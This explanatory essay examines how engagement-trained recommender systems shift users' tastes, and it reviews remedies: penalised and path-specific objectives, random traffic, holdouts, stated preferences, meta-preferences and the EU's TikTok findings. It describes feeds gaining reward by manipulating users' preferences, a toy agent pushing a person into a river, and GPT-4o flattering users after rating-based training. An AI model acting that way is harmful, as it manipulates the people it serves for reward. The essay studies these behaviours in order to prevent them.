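The invented news feed gives an example, with click rates as values and all three terms weighted equally. General readers click on 50% of sport articles at first and on 70% after months of sport. Suppose they would click on 55% after months of random articles, and on 60% of politics articles in all three cases. Sport scores higher on engagement alone (0.70 against 0.60), but politics scores higher on the penalised objective (1.80 against 0.70 + 0.50 + 0.55 = 1.75). If months of sport raised the click rate on sport to 80%, however, sport would again score higher, at 1.85, so a large enough change in people's tastes can outweigh the penalty for it.

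Carroll and colleagues tested the method on simulated users, whose true tastes they could look up. These users adjusted their tastes towards what they expected the feed to offer. Users with certain tastes chose more predictably, which made them easier to engage. The table shows the total value of the items users picked, judged by each set of tastes.

| Tastes used to judge the items | Myopic | Reinforcement learning | Penalised myopic | Penalised reinforcement learning |
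|---|---|---|---|---|
| The user's at the time (engagement) | 5.71 | 7.49 | 6.20 | 5.28 |
| The user's initial tastes | 1.99 | −0.08 | 3.61 | 6.21 |
| Tastes after random recommendations | 2.01 | −1.09 | 3.10 | 4.57 |
| Sum | 9.69 | 6.33 | 12.90 | 16.05 |

Ordinary reinforcement learning got the most engagement, but judged by users' initial preferences, the items it recommended had slightly negative value. It had moved nearly everyone's tastes to the same place. Myopic training moved tastes in the same direction, but less far.

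The penalised system was trained to maximise the sum, so it was bound to do well on it. Its engagement was 30% below that of ordinary reinforcement learning. Few companies would voluntarily accept a loss anywhere near that size, although Carroll and colleagues call it slight. Kuaishou, for example, treats a gain of 0.1% in time spent as significant.

These scores come from systems trained directly on the simulated users. A real platform would have to train on its learned model of users instead. Trained this way, penalised reinforcement learning still scored 15.52 with the simulated users themselves. But the learned model gave the unpenalised system a score of 7.17, when its true score was 3.36. Most of the error was in the third row of the table, where the estimate was 1.48 and the true value was −1.83. The model was worst at predicting what people would have been like without the recommender,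 which is what the penalty most depends on. It still ranked the two systems correctly, but their scores were far apart, which made ranking them easier.

The method also depends on the assumed choice rule. The researchers found that it tolerated a somewhat wrong rule, and that a worse rule made its predictions of choices less accurate, which a platform could check. Real people are harder to model, since their tastes also change with their beliefs about the world. Random recommendations are also a doubtful stand-in for no influence. *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems* (2025) cites evidence that people tend to follow even random recommendations closely.

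### Cutting the path through the user's tastes

A penalty has to outweigh the benefit of changing people. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, try to remove that benefit. They call a part of the world "delicate" if it is hard to say what we want for it and easy to do harm by deliberately influencing it. A person's political beliefs are an example. A recommender can benefit from changing these beliefs because recommendations affect opinions and opinions affect later clicks, as in Kasirzadeh and Evans's diagram.

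The remedy removes the first of these links from the training calculation. The system scores each recommendation by the reward it would bring if the user's tastes changed as they would have after some default recommendation. The real recommendation still affects everything else, such as whether the user clicks today.

In the earlier example of a detour, five unappealing items changed a user's tastes and raised total clicks over 30 recommendations from 9 to 15.5. Under a path-specific objective, the later 25 recommendations count as if the click rate had stayed at 30%. The five items then bring 0.5 clicks and the other 25 bring 7.5. The detour scores 8 and the normal feed scores 9, so training favours the normal feed, and it would do so however long the horizon was.

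Farquhar and colleagues illustrate path-specific objectives with an agent fetching an ice cream. The long route earns a reward of 1 because the ice cream melts. The short route earns 10, but a person standing next to a river is blocking it. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river and takes the short route. An agent with a path-specific objective calculates as if the person will stay put, so it takes the long route. If the person falls in for some other reason, this agent takes the short route.

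This flexibility matters for feeds because a reward based on a fixed model of the user would not reflect interests that people acquire for reasons unrelated to the feed. If the designers instead update the model to the user's current tastes at each decision, the feed can follow a new interest but still gains nothing by creating one. The drawback is that the system also exploits changes it causes by accident. When the ice-cream agent acted at random one time in ten, it sometimes pushed the person in by mistake and then used the short route, which raised its average reward to 1.43.

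The calculation needs a model of how someone would behave if they had seen the five unappealing items but had the tastes of someone who hadn't. This never happens, so an experiment can only show how people behave after seeing the items and how they behave without them. Farquhar and colleagues point out that, beyond a single step, no experiment can measure such an effect without further assumptions. Designers therefore have to simulate it. They can simulate how tastes would develop under a trusted default policy, assume a simple rule for how tastes drift, or hold tastes fixed.

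The researchers tried all three in Krueger and colleagues' simulated news feed, where population-based training copies the most successful learners. They changed only the score that decides which learners to copy, calculating it as if the recommendations had not affected readers' interests. Over 100 runs, each version reduced the drift in interests without noticeably harming accuracy, and training took less than 15% longer. Context swapping slowed the drift at first but increased it in the end.

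The fix therefore applied to the outer loop, the source of the incentive. Doing the same on a platform would be harder, because an A/B test records real clicks from people whose tastes may have changed. The company would have to replace some of its measurements with a model's predictions, even though live measurements are the main reason to run a test.

### Why people still change when nothing rewards it

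In the simulated feed, readers' interests kept drifting even after the researchers removed the incentive to cause drift. The simulated readers become more interested in whatever they see, so even random recommendations caused some drift. An accurate feed caused more because it kept showing readers the same topics. The path-specific objective stopped selection from favouring drift, but it didn't prevent drift that arose as a side effect of the recommendations.

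Farquhar and colleagues say the method protects people only if their tastes are stable, in the sense that influence nobody aims for is unlikely to do harm. They suggest that political views may be fairly stable because people encounter persuasion from many directions, but they add that stability is a matter of degree and hard to prove. X's algorithm, however, shifted political attitudes within seven weeks. Nobody has shown that X's training rewarded the shift, so it may have been influence that nobody aimed for.

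Someone also has to decide what counts as delicate. In the simulation, Farquhar and colleagues protected readers' interests but not their loyalty, reasoning that a feed may fairly win loyalty through good service. The mix of readers shifted as fast as before, and a feed could still raise its accuracy by keeping the predictable readers and losing everyone else.

### Random traffic and long holdouts

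A platform could check for such changes by showing items drawn at random from a fixed test set on a small share of visits and recording the responses. This resembles exploration, but the aim is to measure tastes using items the model didn't choose, rather than to find better items. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in click rate from 50% to 52%, the platform needs only about 10,000 responses from each of the two groups it compares, with one response per person.

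Random traffic can show that people's tastes have changed but not that the recommender changed them. To test for that effect, the platform needs a holdout, a randomly chosen group that doesn't get the system under test. If both groups see the same test items after a year, a difference in their responses is good evidence of an effect on tastes. Google's long-running ad tests worked on the same principle. The platform would have to survey people who left, because it can no longer observe their responses.

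The holdout has to run for a long time because a short test can show an effect in the wrong direction. *Retention Induced Biases in a Recommendation System with Heterogeneous Users* (2024) shows that a change can raise retention during an A/B test and permanently lower it afterwards. Suppose a young service gains 100 newcomers a week and has 200 regular users. The current version brings back 40% of newcomers and 95% of regulars each week, and a new version brings back 50% and 93%. After one week the new version looks better, with 236 people returning instead of 230. But the losses among regulars build up as the service grows, and in the long run it would have about 714 regulars with the new version, compared with 800 with the old one.

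Holdouts have their own problems, and *Validation of massively-parallel adaptive testing using dynamic control matching* (2023) describes some of them. Keeping the holdout group comparable with everyone else is difficult, and a company that repeatedly tunes its system against the same holdout may fit the system to that group's quirks. The main group's system can also influence people in the holdout through their friends, as Li and colleagues note about A/B tests in general.

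A shared training log has the same effect. A holdout recommender that learns only from its own small group avoids this, but it may perform worse simply because it has less data. Brennan and colleagues describe a compromise in which two models are each trained on data from one of two equally sized groups of users, and the remaining users are left out of the comparison. Both models are then equally limited by the smaller amount of data, though neither is quite the model that serves the public.

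*A survey on the impacts of recommender systems* (2024) argues that researchers should track a feedback loop's effects each time the recommender retrains. This is feasible with weekly retraining but not for a model that updates every minute, so researchers would have to measure the effects daily or weekly instead.

Remedies that users can see may also become part of the loop. The sleep reminders were meant to get people off a video app, but the app's recommender seems to have learned from the reminders how to keep people on it. Luo and colleagues conclude that platforms should judge such interventions by the training signal they create as well as by their immediate effect. The same test should apply to warning labels and prompts to take a break.

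### Ranking by what people say they want

A platform could also change the goal, ranking items by what users say they want instead of what they watch. It might ask people which topics they'd like more of, give more weight to a "not interested" button, or survey them a day later about whether their time was well spent. A model can learn to predict these answers as it does clicks. Watch time would then no longer count as approval when people can't look away from videos they dislike.

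Asking users about their preferences also has drawbacks. Ashton and Franklin (2022), in *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, point out that people may report their preferences inaccurately and can be swayed by a question's wording. Most people also rarely answer, so the model has less to learn from. Even when they do, the system may not serve them well, as OpenAI found when it added thumbs-up ratings to GPT-4o's training and the model began flattering users.

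A better objective doesn't break the loop either. General readers who have come to love sport after months of seeing it in their feeds will say that they want more. Stated preferences help most when what people do differs from what they want, and least when the feed has changed what they want.

### Preferences about preferences

Some changes in taste are welcome. Ashton and Franklin argue that penalties and path-specific objectives both miss this, because neither accounts for how people feel about the change. They think a solution requires knowing people's meta-preferences, which are preferences about their own preferences. For example, someone may enjoy a film but wish they didn't. One of the two authors dislikes mushrooms but would like to like them, so a feed that gradually taught that author to enjoy mushroom recipes would be causing a welcome preference shift.

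Most people are happy to acquire new tastes by learning, but object if somebody else engineers the change without their permission. Ashton and Franklin therefore suggest asking for consent. If a recommender could predict how an item would affect someone, it could describe the effect before showing the item, a little like film ratings that warn about violence. It could also show users the tastes it has inferred so that they could correct mistakes, for example by saying that the 1970s musicals they watched last week were an exception.

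A system that can change preferences might also change meta-preferences and then obtain consent honestly. Ashton and Franklin concede this objection and say nobody knows how easy it would be, but they expect meta-preferences to be more stable than preferences. For example, a nearby burger bar may change what someone wants for lunch but probably won't change their wish to be healthy, though a serious illness can.

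Consent can also depend on when a person is asked. Bob, the potential conspiracy theorist in the example from Carroll and colleagues, would refuse consent beforehand and give it afterwards. Carroll and colleagues similarly point out that when a system periodically relearns a person's wishes, someone whose wishes it has already shaped may just ask to stay as they are. They think it would be useful to let people explicitly rate changes in their own preferences, which their model doesn't allow. But a designer would still have to decide whether Bob's earlier or later rating counts.

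Farquhar and colleagues would presumably answer that their method is meant to avoid such questions. It removes the incentive to change people in any direction, so nobody has to write down which tastes are desirable. This defends against deliberate manipulation, but it also removes the incentive to help with the mushrooms.

Not every remedy needs meta-preferences. A holdout can measure a shift, and a path-specific objective can stop rewarding it, without asking users anything. But a platform needs something like meta-preferences to decide which of the measured shifts to prevent. It couldn't ask before each of the 400 videos a user may see in a day, but it could ask new users which interests they would like to develop and which they would rather not, then judge later changes against their answers.

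### What European law requires

Platforms have little commercial reason to adopt a remedy that reduces engagement. The European Union's Digital Services Act puts some pressure on those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Article 34 requires them to assess the systemic risks of their services at least once a year, and before launching features likely to have a critical impact on those risks. The assessment must cover the design of their recommender systems. Article 35 requires reasonable, proportionate and effective measures against the risks, which can include testing and adapting the recommender. Article 38 requires them to offer, for each recommender, at least one option that isn't based on profiling, the automated use of personal data to predict things such as someone's interests. Article 40 lets approved researchers request data to study systemic risks, and requires platforms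 to explain their algorithms to regulators who ask.

The main case about recommendations concerns TikTok. In February 2026, the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* listed the app's highly personalised recommender among its addictive features, along with infinite scroll and autoplay. A second notice, the Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's 'For You' feed in breach*, followed on 6 November. It concerns a feedback loop in which the more a user interacts with a type of content, the more of it the feed recommends, even if the content is about sadness, isolation or body image. According to Martin's *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful 'rabbit holes'* (2026), officials called this the first time EU regulators had directly challenged a major platform's engagement-based recommendations.

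A risk assessment can reveal little about how a feed behaves, as TikTok's 2025 report shows. In *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?*, Isola (2026) found that the report acknowledges the risk of repeated exposure but gives a single rating to a broad category that also covers dangerous challenges and extended use. The rating is "Medium-High" before safeguards and "Medium" after them. The report has little on what the feed shows people after they watch a first video on a sensitive theme. TikTok's main safeguard is to space out similar videos, but the report doesn't specify how much repetition is allowed. As evidence for the lower rating, TikTok cites removals of videos that break its rules. Removal figures can't show whether the spacing works, because it applies to videos that don't break the rules.

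According to The Brussels Times' *EU flags TikTok’s algorithm for amplifying mental health and body image risks* (2026), the European Commission wants TikTok to rely more on users' explicit preferences, stop using viewing time as a signal for recommendations, make its controls easier to use, and test its algorithm regularly. The Commission found that pressing "not interested" may not be enough to change what the feed shows, because viewing time takes priority.

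These findings are preliminary. TikTok can still reply and has called them "fundamentally inaccurate", according to Euronews' *EU tells TikTok to change 'harmful' feed over 'rabbit hole effect'* (2026). If the Commission confirms them, it can fine the company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover. In *EU-Kommission entdeckt bei TikTok das Kaninchenloch* (2026), Zentrum für Digitalrechte und Demokratie counts this as the fifth preliminary finding against TikTok, complains that none has yet had far-reaching consequences, and argues that the Commission could already step in.

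### Does the law reach the training loop?

The DSA addresses the loop only indirectly. The option without profiling lets a person leave the personalised feed, but the platform's model keeps learning from everyone who stays. The people who switch also can't serve as a random holdout group, because they chose to switch, as most of the chronological-feed users in the X experiment had.

Researcher access could help more than it does now. The survey of recommenders' impacts suggests letting vetted researchers run controlled studies on platforms, but Article 40 of the Digital Services Act only gives them data. Researchers can rarely tell from logs alone whether someone's tastes changed or the feed offered them different things, so they would learn most from a platform that already kept random traffic and a holdout. The Act requires neither.

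Yearly risk assessments don't suit a system that learns continually. A model that updates every minute changes more than 500,000 times between assessments, and its weights can drift without anyone launching a new feature. Regular testing, which the Commission now asks of TikTok, would narrow this gap if the tests measured how users change as well as what the feed shows them.

The demand about viewing time would affect the training loop most directly, since it could remove a signal the model learns from. Its effect would depend on how the Commission defines a "signal". TikTok might stop feeding viewing time into its ranking model but keep using it in A/B tests to choose between versions of that model. Viewing time would then still shape the feed through the outer loop.
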